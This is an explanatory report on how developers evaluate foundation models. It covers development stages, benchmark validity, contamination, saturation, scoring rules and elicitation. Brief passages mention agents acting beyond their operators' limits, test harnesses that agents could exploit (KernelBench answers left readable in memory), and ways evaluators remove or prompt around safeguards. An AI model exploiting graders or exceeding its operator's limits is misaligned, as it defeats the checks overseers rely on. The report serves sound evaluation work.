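# Evaluating foundation models during development, and what developers are responsible for

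## What an evaluation is and where it fits in the making of a model

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, such as text from much of the public web, and used as the basis for many different products. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service software. A model's developer is the organisation that trains it and decides whether to release it. An evaluation is an experiment that measures what a model or a product built on it can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do. Developers start running evaluations before the main training begins and continue after release. Early results help them choose data and training methods, and later results help them decide whether staff should use the model and whether customers should get it.

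For most of the history of machine learning, a developer built a model for one task, such as separating spam from ordinary mail. The developer trained the model on part of the data and measured its accuracy once, at the end, on the rest. The result was informative because the model was tested on the task it would be used for, with examples it had never seen. Foundation models, however, have no single task, and their training data are so broad that they may already include the test questions or close copies of them, a problem known as contamination.

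*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, the 2021 Stanford University report that introduced the term, treats a foundation model as unfinished. Other people adapt it to tasks that its developer may never have considered, so a score on any one task reflects the adaptation as well as the model. The report proposes measuring both the model itself and adapted versions of it, and accounting for the data and computing used in each adaptation.

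Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, describes a further shift in what is tested, from models that answer one prompt at a time to agents, which work in a loop, choose their own next step and use tools such as a web browser. Tests have not kept up well. Steunebrink cites audits that found scoring programs an agent could exploit, contaminated data and missing statistics in widely used agent tests.

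### The stages of making a model

A developer starts work on a new model by training many small trial models that differ in a single choice, such as the mix of training data, and comparing their scores. Engineers call these comparisons ablations. OpenEvals' *What is model evaluation about?*, part of a guidebook for people who build and test models, recommends tests for this stage that give a signal stronger than the noise but run quickly and with little compute, because a developer will run a great many of them. The developer can then use scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's size and training to its performance, to predict from the small models how well a large one will perform.

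The next stage is pretraining, the long and expensive run in which the full-sized model learns from the broad data. A language model does this mostly by predicting the next piece of text. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during the run. OpenEvals recommends evaluating them while the run is still going, to confirm that the model is still improving and has not started to get worse after a disturbance in training.

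A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent, typically by training it on examples of good responses and then rewarding better ones. Because post-training changes the model's behaviour so much, a test that works well on the pretrained model may work poorly on the finished assistant, and vice versa.

Once the model is useful, the developer's own staff start to work with it, often well before any customer does. Internal use should be treated as a separate stage because harm can begin there, or even earlier, during testing. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) was published that October by the US standards institute NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA. It sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation in which an agent takes significant actions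 that nobody told it to take, and so breaches the limits its operator had set.

A developer can release a model by giving customers access through a product or a programming interface, or by publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot take them back. Testing continues after release because public use exposes the model to users, tools and forms of attack that earlier tests did not cover. Developers also often return a released model to post-training and issue an update, so the stages do not always run in order.

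The consequences of a bad evaluation result depend on when developers get it. If the result is for a trial model, they lose a few days' work. If it is for a finished model, they may need to do more post-training and release the model late. Once a model's weights are public, the result is useful for little more than warning people.

### Evaluations, benchmarks, red-teaming, monitoring and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule for comparing models. To run one, a team must also decide how to word the prompts, what settings and tools to give the model, how many attempts to allow, and who or what will grade the output. These decisions make up the protocol, and teams that use the same benchmark under different protocols are running different experiments.

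A benchmark's name may not show exactly which test produced a score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a statement that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. The figure is the model's accuracy on the advanced portion of MATH-500, one version of the test, and comes from a group of results compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis.

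Authors use the word "evaluation" in different senses. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for a set of tasks put to a model, and calls the whole activity a "testing run". The paper is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which joins government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. According to a footnote, others often call the set of tasks a "benchmark" and the activity an "evaluation", and this report does the same. When a developer says it ran forty evaluations, readers need to know which sense it meant.

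In red-teaming, people deliberately try, by hand or with programs, to make a system misbehave, for instance by disguising a forbidden request as a harmless one. This is closer to a search than to a measurement. A red team can show that a weakness exists, but if it finds none, that shows only that those attackers did not succeed in the time they had. Red-teaming becomes more like an evaluation when the organisers fix in advance who attacks, for how long and what counts as success.

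Monitoring means observing a system in real use. The monitor does not choose the inputs, so the cause of a behaviour is harder to identify, but the inputs are genuine, which no test can guarantee. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, makes the same distinction by placing verification, the check that a system works as specified, under development, and monitoring under control.

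An audit checks whether an organisation met a stated standard or kept a promise. An auditor may rerun some tests, and may also read records and interview staff to learn whether the developer tested the model it released and reported the results faithfully. Writers on AI also use "audit" loosely for almost any test by an outsider.

### Capability, tendency and safeguards

Three kinds of test can address the worry that a model could help someone break into a company's network. A capability test gives the model practice networks to attack, with its refusals switched off or worked around, and counts the successes. A test of tendency, called propensity in the technical literature, measures what the model does when left to choose. It might count how often an agent with a routine maintenance job accesses machines outside its assignment. A safeguard test measures how hard an attacker has to work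 to get past safeguards, which are the technical measures that a developer adds to stop users from obtaining harmful information or actions.

One kind of evaluation result cannot replace another. For example, a model that refuses every item on a capability test may still be able to do them all. NAAIMES therefore asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off and to explain why that choice suits the test's purpose. Capability tests also depend on elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that the model shows the level of ability the test is meant to measure. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. Even strong safeguards offer little protection if someone steals the model's weights and removes the safeguards.

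A capability score still leaves open how much the model adds to what people could do without it. Uplift studies address this by comparing people who have the model with people who have only the usual means, such as an internet search. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, makes the case for such comparisons in Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. If a search engine already gives instructions for an explosive, a test of the model should count only what the model supplies beyond them. The Forum does not want this to be the rule everywhere: with harmful bias, it may matter more whether a system is biased at all than whether it is more biased than the alternatives. Guidance on uplift is still at an early stage. NIST put out a first draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November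 2026, with comments due by 22 February. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term NIST now uses in much of its writing where it used to say AI.)

Being able to do a task is also different from doing it reliably. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 70% of the time. If it fails on the same tasks every time, a company can avoid giving it those tasks. If it fails on different tasks each time, the company cannot plan around the failures, even though average accuracy is the same. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability improved only marginally between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. They call the findings preliminary. The benchmarks were few, and stronger models have appeared since. The difference between ability and reliability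 does not depend on these results, and it affects how many times an evaluator should run each item.

### Models, products and the parties who test them

Most people use a model only through a product, which adds its own instructions, data, tools and filters. The product often comes from a deployer, meaning an organisation that puts someone else's model into a product or service. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing both the model and the product. The product behaves differently from the model alone, so testing it is the best guide to how safe it is for users. Comparing the two shows how much the safeguards contribute. Testing the model is also efficient, because one weakness in it can reach every product built on it.

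Research has still focused more on evaluating models than on the systems built with them. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (2024) called for a wider view, and two years later *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore AISI, the government's AI safety institute, made much the same complaint. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes one attempt to fill the gap, a pilot that paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. How much error was acceptable in these cases depended on the use, since a clinic can accept far less than a customer-service desk. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* that nobody can say definitively which model is best without knowing the task.

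Several companies may serve the same model, and NAAIMES warns that the results may differ materially between them. One provider may limit how much text the model can take in at once, while another may store its weights at lower precision to save memory. An evaluator who does not record the provider and its settings may be unable to say later exactly what was tested.

Four parties test models. The developer has by far the best access because it alone holds the early checkpoints and the training data, and before release no one else can test the model without its permission. The deployer knows the product and its users but usually can't inspect the model's internals. An outside evaluator is an organisation independent of the developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its evaluations. It brings a new perspective and ideally has no stake in the result, but it depends on the developer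 for access and often has little money or computing power.

Governments write guidance and rules, and some also run evaluations. NIST began in the late 1960s with automated fingerprint identification and has since run hundreds of evaluations covering thousands of systems, according to its *SI measurement and evaluation*. Kelley (2026) reported in July, in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, that NIST's newest programme grades models on data that NIST keeps to itself, which protects against contamination in a way that a public benchmark cannot. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models since November 2023 to inform government, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It is also an outside evaluator for the companies whose models it tests.

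### The evaluation cycle

Whoever evaluates a model designs an evaluation, runs it, analyses the results, and uses them to plan the next one. Several organisations have published versions of this cycle, and four of those versions cover most of the variation.

NIST released a draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026 and described it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft has three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. It covers only automated benchmarks, which NIST says are common but cannot meet every objective. The Frontier Model Forum divides safety evaluations inside companies into four stages: design, implementation, interpretation and disclosure.

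Reuel and colleagues asked what should accompany a published result. They screened 748 papers, kept 52 and coded 730 separate recommendations. They derived five categories from these recommendations: design, before execution, execution, lifecycle, and reporting and publication.

NIST published its other draft, AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, in August 2026. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification, and validation", and the framework helps an organisation build its own assessment from a set of events, as a decathlon is made up of ten. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the framework's four stages as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate.

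The boundaries between stages do not line up exactly, but a rough matching is possible:

| Part of the work | NIST, AI 800-2 draft | Frontier Model Forum | Reuel and colleagues | NIST, TEVV-Athlon draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling the purpose | Objectives and benchmarks | Design | Design | Articulate and organize |
| Preparing the test | Implementing and running | Implementation | Before execution | Define and construct |
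| Running it | Implementing and running | Implementation | Execution | Apply and measure |
| Interpreting the results | Analysing and reporting | Interpretation | Execution | Synthesize and interrogate |
| Publishing | Analysing and reporting | Disclosure | Reporting and publication | No separate stage |
| Keeping the test usable | No separate stage | No separate stage | Lifecycle | No separate stage |

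All four put the purpose before the choice of test. This order guards against the temptation to run whatever benchmark is at hand and decide afterwards what it measured. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four are not fully independent. Reuel and colleagues fitted their categories to existing frameworks as well as to the papers, and the NAAIMES guidance says it builds on the draft of AI 800-2, whose first two parts it follows closely.

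The versions differ mostly because they serve different purposes. Reuel and colleagues give preparation its own category, with pilot runs, held-back items and checks for contamination, because a mistake there spoils everything that comes after. Only they give a category to what happens to a test later, including who may use its data and who maintains it. TEVV-Athlon has no stage for publication because it is meant for organisations that want to make a decision, and for them the last stage matters most. Even so, Marks, a risk consultant, expects pressure to turn the framework into a checklist, and warns that a company can complete every step without learning whether it tested for the right risk.

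Both NIST documents are voluntary, and neither seems to be final. Comments on AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026 and those on TEVV-Athlon on 6 October, but in early December NIST's page on measurement and evaluation listed no finished version of either. NIST also invited comment on the definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, so these may still change. The NIST centre that released AI 800-2 was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and documents from the same year use both names.

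None of the four versions has a separate stage for acting on the result and planning the next test accordingly, which is the step that makes the sequence a cycle. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from France's national institute for AI evaluation that comes closer to including this step. The institute recommends that evaluators short of time or money first establish which decision the work will inform, who will make it, and what results would change what happens next.

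## Deciding what to measure and choosing the test

An evaluator can choose a test by starting from the decision its result will inform. A developer choosing between two mixes of training data needs a test that ranks the resulting models correctly, and it does not matter if every score is a few points too high. The same error could mislead a developer deciding whether to release a model, who may need to know whether its ability has passed a certain level.

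NAAIMES advises evaluators to settle the evaluation's purpose and then define the construct, meaning the ability or tendency they intend to measure. The definition should be precise, separate the construct's parts and acknowledge what it leaves out. It also helps to write down the claim the evaluation will test, in a form the results could contradict. Evaluators have a sound basis for choosing a method only after they have taken these steps.

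### A worked example: danger in biology

The question "Is this model dangerous in biology?" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify who would misuse the model, what they could do without it, or whether its safeguards are in place.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Anyone could remove the safeguards from published weights, so the developer should test the model with its refusals removed. Suppose also that the main worry is that the model could help untrained people succeed at laboratory work they would otherwise fail at. The developer could then test the claim that people with no laboratory training who use the model complete harmless laboratory tasks at most ten percentage points more often than similar people who have only an internet search. A difference of thirty points would refute this claim. The ten-point limit is arbitrary, and a real developer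 would have to justify the limit it chose.

The construct is the practical help a model gives novices, including help with finding a suitable method, planning the work, carrying it out and diagnosing failed steps. The claim does not cover trained biologists, specialised AI tools for designing proteins, the difficulty of obtaining materials, or agents that control laboratory equipment. Unless the developer states these exclusions, readers may take a good result to mean that the model is safe in biology generally.

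| Test | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|
| Uplift study: novices attempt the tasks with the model or with only a search engine | Direct. The result can refute the claim. |
| Biologists grade the model's advice on failed experiments | Partial. It covers one part of the construct and does not show whether novices could follow the advice. |
| Multiple-choice biology exam | Weak. A very low score makes a large effect unlikely, but a high score settles little because a search engine can supply the same facts. |
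| Count of refusals of dangerous requests | None. People who download the weights can remove the refusals. |
| Test of whether the model volunteers dangerous information | None. The people in the claim are asking for help. |
| Field test with ordinary users | None. Hardly any of them attempt laboratory work. |

If the developer planned to offer the model only through its own servers, the safeguards would stay in place and the refusal count would matter, but for a different claim. The uplift study has a weakness too, because its harmless tasks may be easier or harder than the dangerous ones they stand in for. It is also slow and expensive, so a developer could reasonably start with the exam and pay for the study only if the model scores well. A small study that finds no difference would not establish the original claim, partly because it may include too few people and tasks to detect a difference.

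### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which an evaluation measures what it claims to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers measure traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. NIST gives the example of people making claims about a model's mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured its accuracy at answering mathematics problems. A model can reach the right answer by reasoning or by remembering a similar problem.

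Developers can look for evidence of validity by comparing scores across benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two patterns to look for. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, which is called convergent validity. Discriminant validity means that the mathematics scores are more closely related to each other than to scores for other abilities. If they were just as closely related to scores on a law exam, the benchmarks might only be measuring how capable a model is overall.

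In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark creators deal with validity. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then chose 445 papers that presented a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each paper, they recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its creators' claims.

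Almost all of these papers had at least one weakness. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". In 61.2% of cases, the benchmark measured a combination of several abilities. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

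The exact percentages are less certain than they look. Two reviewers assessed the same paper in only 46 cases, and their average agreement was 0.524, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. However, disagreement between reviewers can't explain why statistical testing was so rare.

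Bean and colleagues turned their findings into an eight-part checklist. It tells benchmark creators to:

- define the phenomenon
- measure nothing else
- choose representative items
- acknowledge the limits of reused data
- prepare for contamination
- use statistics to compare models
- analyse errors
- justify the benchmark's validity.

Test items should be representative of the ability being measured. For example, AIME, a mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score would therefore not predict how well it handles large numbers.

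They also applied the checklist to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. Its creators wrote the problems from scratch and described their scope clearly. But the problems require reading comprehension as well as logic, and the benchmark does not separate the two. A model can also reason correctly and still get the wrong answer because of an arithmetic mistake, so Bean and colleagues suggest letting it answer with an expression for the scoring program to calculate. They concluded that GSM8K is generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but that people who use it as evidence of "logical reasoning" need to explain the connection. Because validity depends on the claim being made, an evaluator who uses a benchmark for a new purpose has to check its validity again.

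### Vetting an existing benchmark

Most evaluators use benchmarks that somebody else built. NAAIMES recommends reading the items by hand where possible, and recording whether the benchmark measures the construct directly, is related to it in theory, or predicts some outcome of interest. The difficulty has to suit the models, because a test cannot separate models that all score close to zero or full marks. Human scores on the same items help to show whether a score of 10% is poor or impressive.

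A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer distinguish between the best models and their scores are near the highest the test seems to allow. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, devised an index of saturation from the scores of the top five models. If s₁ is the best score, s₅ is the fifth best and n is the number of items, they calculate:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

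R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE estimates the random error in the gap between the two scores, and R is the gap relative to that error. The index approaches 1 as the gap disappears. On a test of 10,000 items, the index is about 0.02 when the top and fifth scores are 90% and 80%, and 0.82 when they are 90% and 88%.

Akhtar and colleagues counted a benchmark as highly saturated if it scored 0.7 or above on their index, and 29 of their 60 benchmarks did. That count depends heavily on the formula, which divides by the square root of n instead of the standard n to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating. With the standard calculation, the gap between 90% and 88% in the example would be about four and a half times the random error, enough to separate the models easily. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full item count, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same one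 of five saturation bands, although their order changed little. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so, though the formula itself accounts for part of the effect of size. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. A saturated benchmark may still be useful if the decision depends only on whether a model can do the task, because high scores on a valid test can mean that models have mastered the task.

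Item quality is harder to judge from scores alone. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. Three experts had checked every problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One problem's tests required a function with a particular name, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

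The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI audited, but it amounts to about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole set. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so there was much less room for improvement than the 19 percentage points between that score and 100%.

Cheaper checks can help find bad items. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a statistical method that estimates item characteristics and model ability together from the models' answers. An item that strong models get wrong and weak models get right is suspect. Across seven benchmarks and 114 models, 81% of the items that Land's indicator flagged had a wrong or subjective answer key, compared with 3% of the rest. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes using language models as auditors. Checking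 50 complex agent tasks with five models cost less than $15 and revealed defects in benchmarks that people had already reviewed, though experts still had to confirm the findings.

Contamination can make even a well-written item useless. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) measured the effect by training small language models on data containing zero to 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's test questions. Scores rose with the number of copies, sharply at around 100, and larger models gained more.

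How much contamination matters again depends on whether the decision needs a ranking or an accurate score. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) calibrated a measure of contamination on 74 models that the researchers had deliberately contaminated or kept clean, then applied it to 47 public models. Contamination raised scores by similar amounts across models, so it seldom changed their order. But the 47 were fairly old models with published weights, such as Llama 2, so the result may not hold for the newest commercial models.

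Evaluators can look for contamination by asking a model to recite test items. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified, using one model to question three others from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce a human-written fix or exact details of the problem. Evaluators can also write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores drop, as they did when other researchers tried this with GSM8K. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and at the time recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. According to OpenAI, leading models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so evaluators may have to vet a test again within a year.

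### Private and blind test sets

Keeping test items secret is one defence against contamination, and NIST's newest testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), relies on it. In the programme's road map, dated 24 July 2026, NIST (2026) invites organisations with unpublished data to submit a dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. It also invites developers to submit models and see how they compare with others on data that none of the models trained on.

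NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the programme's first three tests. One has 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that confine single electrons. Another has 10,000 trials in which models help curate variants in the human genome. The third has 3,000 trials in which models identify public safety events in images. At launch, NIST had results for one example model. It plans to publish scores with measures of uncertainty and hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that performance on these tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones.

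Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was possible because engineers could read the problem descriptions, the hidden tests and the original fixes. Outsiders can read AITE's test plans and see its scores, but they have to rely on NIST or the data's owner to notice errors in an answer key. Private questions can also leak, because an evaluator who tests a model on its developer's servers has to send the questions there.

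Keeping a test private also doesn't stop it from becoming too easy. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though only four of their 60 were private, which is too few to settle the question. They suggest rotating hidden portions of a test, and Bean and colleagues recommend holding some items back. If an evaluator publishes part of a test and keeps a comparable part private, outsiders can inspect the quality of the items, and a much higher score on the public part may indicate contamination.

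### Choosing and combining methods

Automated tests are cheap to repeat, and they apply the same scoring to every model. However, NAAIMES warns that they can draw developers towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score. It recommends choosing automation deliberately and checking automatic scores against human judgements on a sample of answers.

Experts can judge work that has no single right answer, such as a diagnosis or a research plan, but their time is expensive and they may disagree. Uplift studies are the most direct way to find out how much a model helps people, but a new model may come out before the results are ready. Red-teaming is better at finding failures that nobody thought to put in a benchmark. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that practitioners have not agreed on its scope, structure or criteria, and that most testing is still in English. Red-teaming can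 also harm testers, who may spend long periods reading disturbing material.

In field testing, people use a system for ordinary purposes and evaluators study what happens. NIST points out that this can show how often the system helps or harms people and which people it affects. Field testing is unlikely to reveal rare or malicious uses.

NIST combined three of these methods in the pilot of its ARIA programme. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report that five organisations submitted seven applications, which covered three tasks: discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around dietary needs, and planning travel. NIST chose the tasks as harmless stand-ins. Plot spoilers, for example, represented private or dangerous information that a system should withhold.

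Each application faced scripted prompts, red teamers trying to break its rules, and field testers using it normally. The meal planner's script had eight prompts, including requests to adapt a Fourth of July barbecue for a vegetarian and for someone with coeliac disease. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how NIST combined expert labels with questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. They converted everything to a risk scale from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. NIST published these scores for three of the applications:

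| Method | Travel planner | Television | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Scores are not comparable across columns because each column covers a different application and task, but the method that produced the worst score also varies from column to column. A team using only scripted prompts would have thought well of the travel planner, and one using only field testing would have missed the meal planner's poor result.

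Greenberg and colleagues offer several explanations for the meal planner's scores. Its users may have overlooked faults that the experts noticed, the application may have handled scripted prompts badly, or the script may not have resembled real use. We cannot tell from the pilot which of these is right. The high score also came from a small sample, and that sample determined the overall score, which was defined as the worst of the three. NIST had no measure of uncertainty for the scores and did not use them to rank models. The pilot is good evidence that methods can disagree, though it offers little help in deciding which one to believe.

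### The dispute over whose harms to measure

On 31 March 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups sent NIST comments on AI 800-2, its draft guidance on automated benchmarks. NFHA had tried out the draft on its own test of whether several language models, when recommending homes to buyers, steered them towards different areas according to race. The *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) argues that the most consequential choices come at the start, when evaluators decide what to measure and why. A team can follow every later step correctly and still miss discrimination if nobody made detecting it an objective.

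The groups want evaluations in sensitive fields such as housing, lending and employment to cover two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment would occur if two buyers made identical requests and the model recommended different neighbourhoods because of their race. Disparate impact can occur when a rule that never mentions race still puts one group at a disadvantage. The groups also ask NIST to support new benchmarks for these fields, recommend involving legal and compliance staff, and call for monitoring after release. NFHA found that automatic scoring alone was not enough for its housing test, because people checking the raw data caught invented answers and faulty prompts that the scoring had missed.

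NIST has reasons not to accept all of this. The draft is a voluntary guide to one method, so it cannot require anything, and monitoring after release is outside its subject. A general guide also cannot list the harms that matter in every industry. Whether a housing tool has a disparate impact may depend on the company's data and customers as much as on the model, so a test of the model alone could miss it.

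The groups have a stronger case on the choice of objectives. Evaluators tend to use existing benchmarks, which NFHA says were not designed to detect steering or other discrimination based on location. Developers then improve what evaluators measure. An evaluator who writes down exclusions, as NAAIMES recommends, would at least have to state that they left out discrimination, but somebody would still have to build a test for it.

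## Designing the experiment

After choosing a test, the evaluator has to set a protocol for presenting the items, querying the model and scoring its answers. NAAIMES recommends a protocol that allows comparisons between models, resembles the conditions of real use and fits the budget. These three principles often conflict.

NAAIMES wants scoring to be the same for every model but allows prompts and settings to differ. A company choosing a model for an existing product should test each candidate with the product's own prompt. A government asking what each model could do for a skilled user should adapt the prompt to each model, because a prompt that confuses a model reveals little about its ability. The evaluator should then spend similar effort on every model, or the comparison will partly measure differences in effort.

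### Items, prompts and settings

An item can list possible answers or ask the model to write its own. Multiple-choice items are easy to score, but models can guess, and real users rarely supply a list of answers. Free-form items are closer to real use but harder to grade. OpenEvals describes another method, in which the evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer and counts the most probable one as its choice. The model writes nothing, so this works on models that cannot yet follow instructions. However, it can overstate the ability of a model that would have written something else if asked for its own answer, and most commercial interfaces do not reveal the probabilities.

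The best answer format for an evaluation changes during development. For small trial models, OpenEvals recommends comparing the probabilities of the possible answers without listing them in the prompt, because models learn to handle lettered options only after long training. Lettered options become useful during the main training run, and free-form answers suit post-trained models, which have to produce useful text. When comparing probabilities, the evaluator should adjust for the length of each answer, since short answers otherwise have an advantage.

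Formatting mistakes in an evaluation can make a model look less capable than it is. Post-trained models are designed for input in a particular layout, and some also need a system prompt, which is standing instructions placed before the user's message. OpenEvals warns that some models do terribly without these. A scoring program can also score a model's preliminary reasoning as its answer unless the evaluator removes the reasoning first.

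Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting it to zero to make results vary less, unless zero is the setting under study. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly across the questions, from one third to 100%. Its true accuracy is 67%. At temperature zero, it always gives its more probable answer, so it correctly answers every question where its chance was above half, and its accuracy rises to 75%. NAAIMES adds that some variation remains even at zero, for example because of how a provider groups requests together.

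Many models also have a reasoning effort setting, which affects how much they reason before answering. Higher effort generally improves results but costs more, so a score applies only to the setting used. An evaluator estimating what a determined attacker could achieve should set effort high, while one estimating what customers will experience should use the product's setting.

Tools such as a web browser or a command line let an agent do more, but they also add new ways for the test to fail. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend telling the agent which versions of its tools it has, stopping the run if an outside service fails, and clearing the test environment between tasks. They cite a fault in KernelBench, which tests models on writing code for graphics processors. The benchmark left the correct answers in the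 processor's memory, where a model's program could read them.

If the test's purpose requires safeguards to be off, the evaluator also has to decide how to remove them. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* describes two common methods. One is to prompt a helpful-only model, which does not refuse requests and can be reused for many tests. The other is to train the model further on the dangerous task being tested, which has to be done separately for each task. Both normally require the developer's help unless the weights are public. An outsider without that help can try to get around the safeguards with clever prompts. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record which methods they tried and how well each one worked.

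### Attempts, scoring rules and baselines

Evaluators often run each item several times and combine the attempts into one score. Mean accuracy is the average share of attempts that succeed. Pass@k counts an item as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Majority vote takes the model's most common answer and checks whether it is right.

Models P and Q are invented examples. Model P has a 30% chance of solving any item on each attempt. Model Q always solves the same 30% of items and never solves the others. The table shows their expected scores over five attempts, assuming the correct answer needs at least three votes to win a majority vote.

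| Scoring rule | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 30% | 30% |
| Any success in five (pass@5) | 83% | 30% |
| Majority vote | 16% | 30% |
| Success on all five | 0.2% | 30% |

Mean accuracy predicts how often a user who takes the first answer will get a correct one. Pass@k suits cases where someone can try repeatedly and recognise success, such as an attacker who will know when a break-in has worked. It is misleading for medical questions from patients, who cannot tell which of five answers is right. Majority vote suits a product that runs the model several times and returns the most common answer. How often a model succeeds on every attempt measures its reliability. Pass@k rises with k, so pass@1 for one model cannot be fairly compared with pass@10 for another.

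The evaluator also needs a rule for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. A program that requires an exact match may reject "sixteen" when the answer key has "16". One that searches the response for the key may accept "not 16", or a response that lists every possible answer. Tests that run a model's code can miss unusual inputs, and Zhu and colleagues found that weak tests inflated scores on KernelBench by 31 percentage points. Where a simple program can check an answer reliably, it is usually preferable to a model grader, which may give different verdicts on the same answer.

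A human baseline is useful when the decision is about replacing or assisting people, as long as their instructions, tools and time are comparable to the model's. An earlier model is a better baseline for measuring progress, but the evaluator should rerun it under the new protocol instead of copying its published score.

An agent that does nothing is a simple baseline that can expose a broken test. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses succeeded 38% of the time, more often than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and doing nothing counted as success on them. Developers can also run a program that carries out the correct solution to each task, because any task it fails may be impossible for a model too.

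### Elicitation and the three-way split

Elicitation can change a result as much as the choice of model does. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists techniques such as breaking a task into parts with prompts, giving the model tools, choosing the best of several answers and having copies of the model criticise each other. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. But attackers differ in skill and budget, so the strongest possible elicitation is not always the relevant one.

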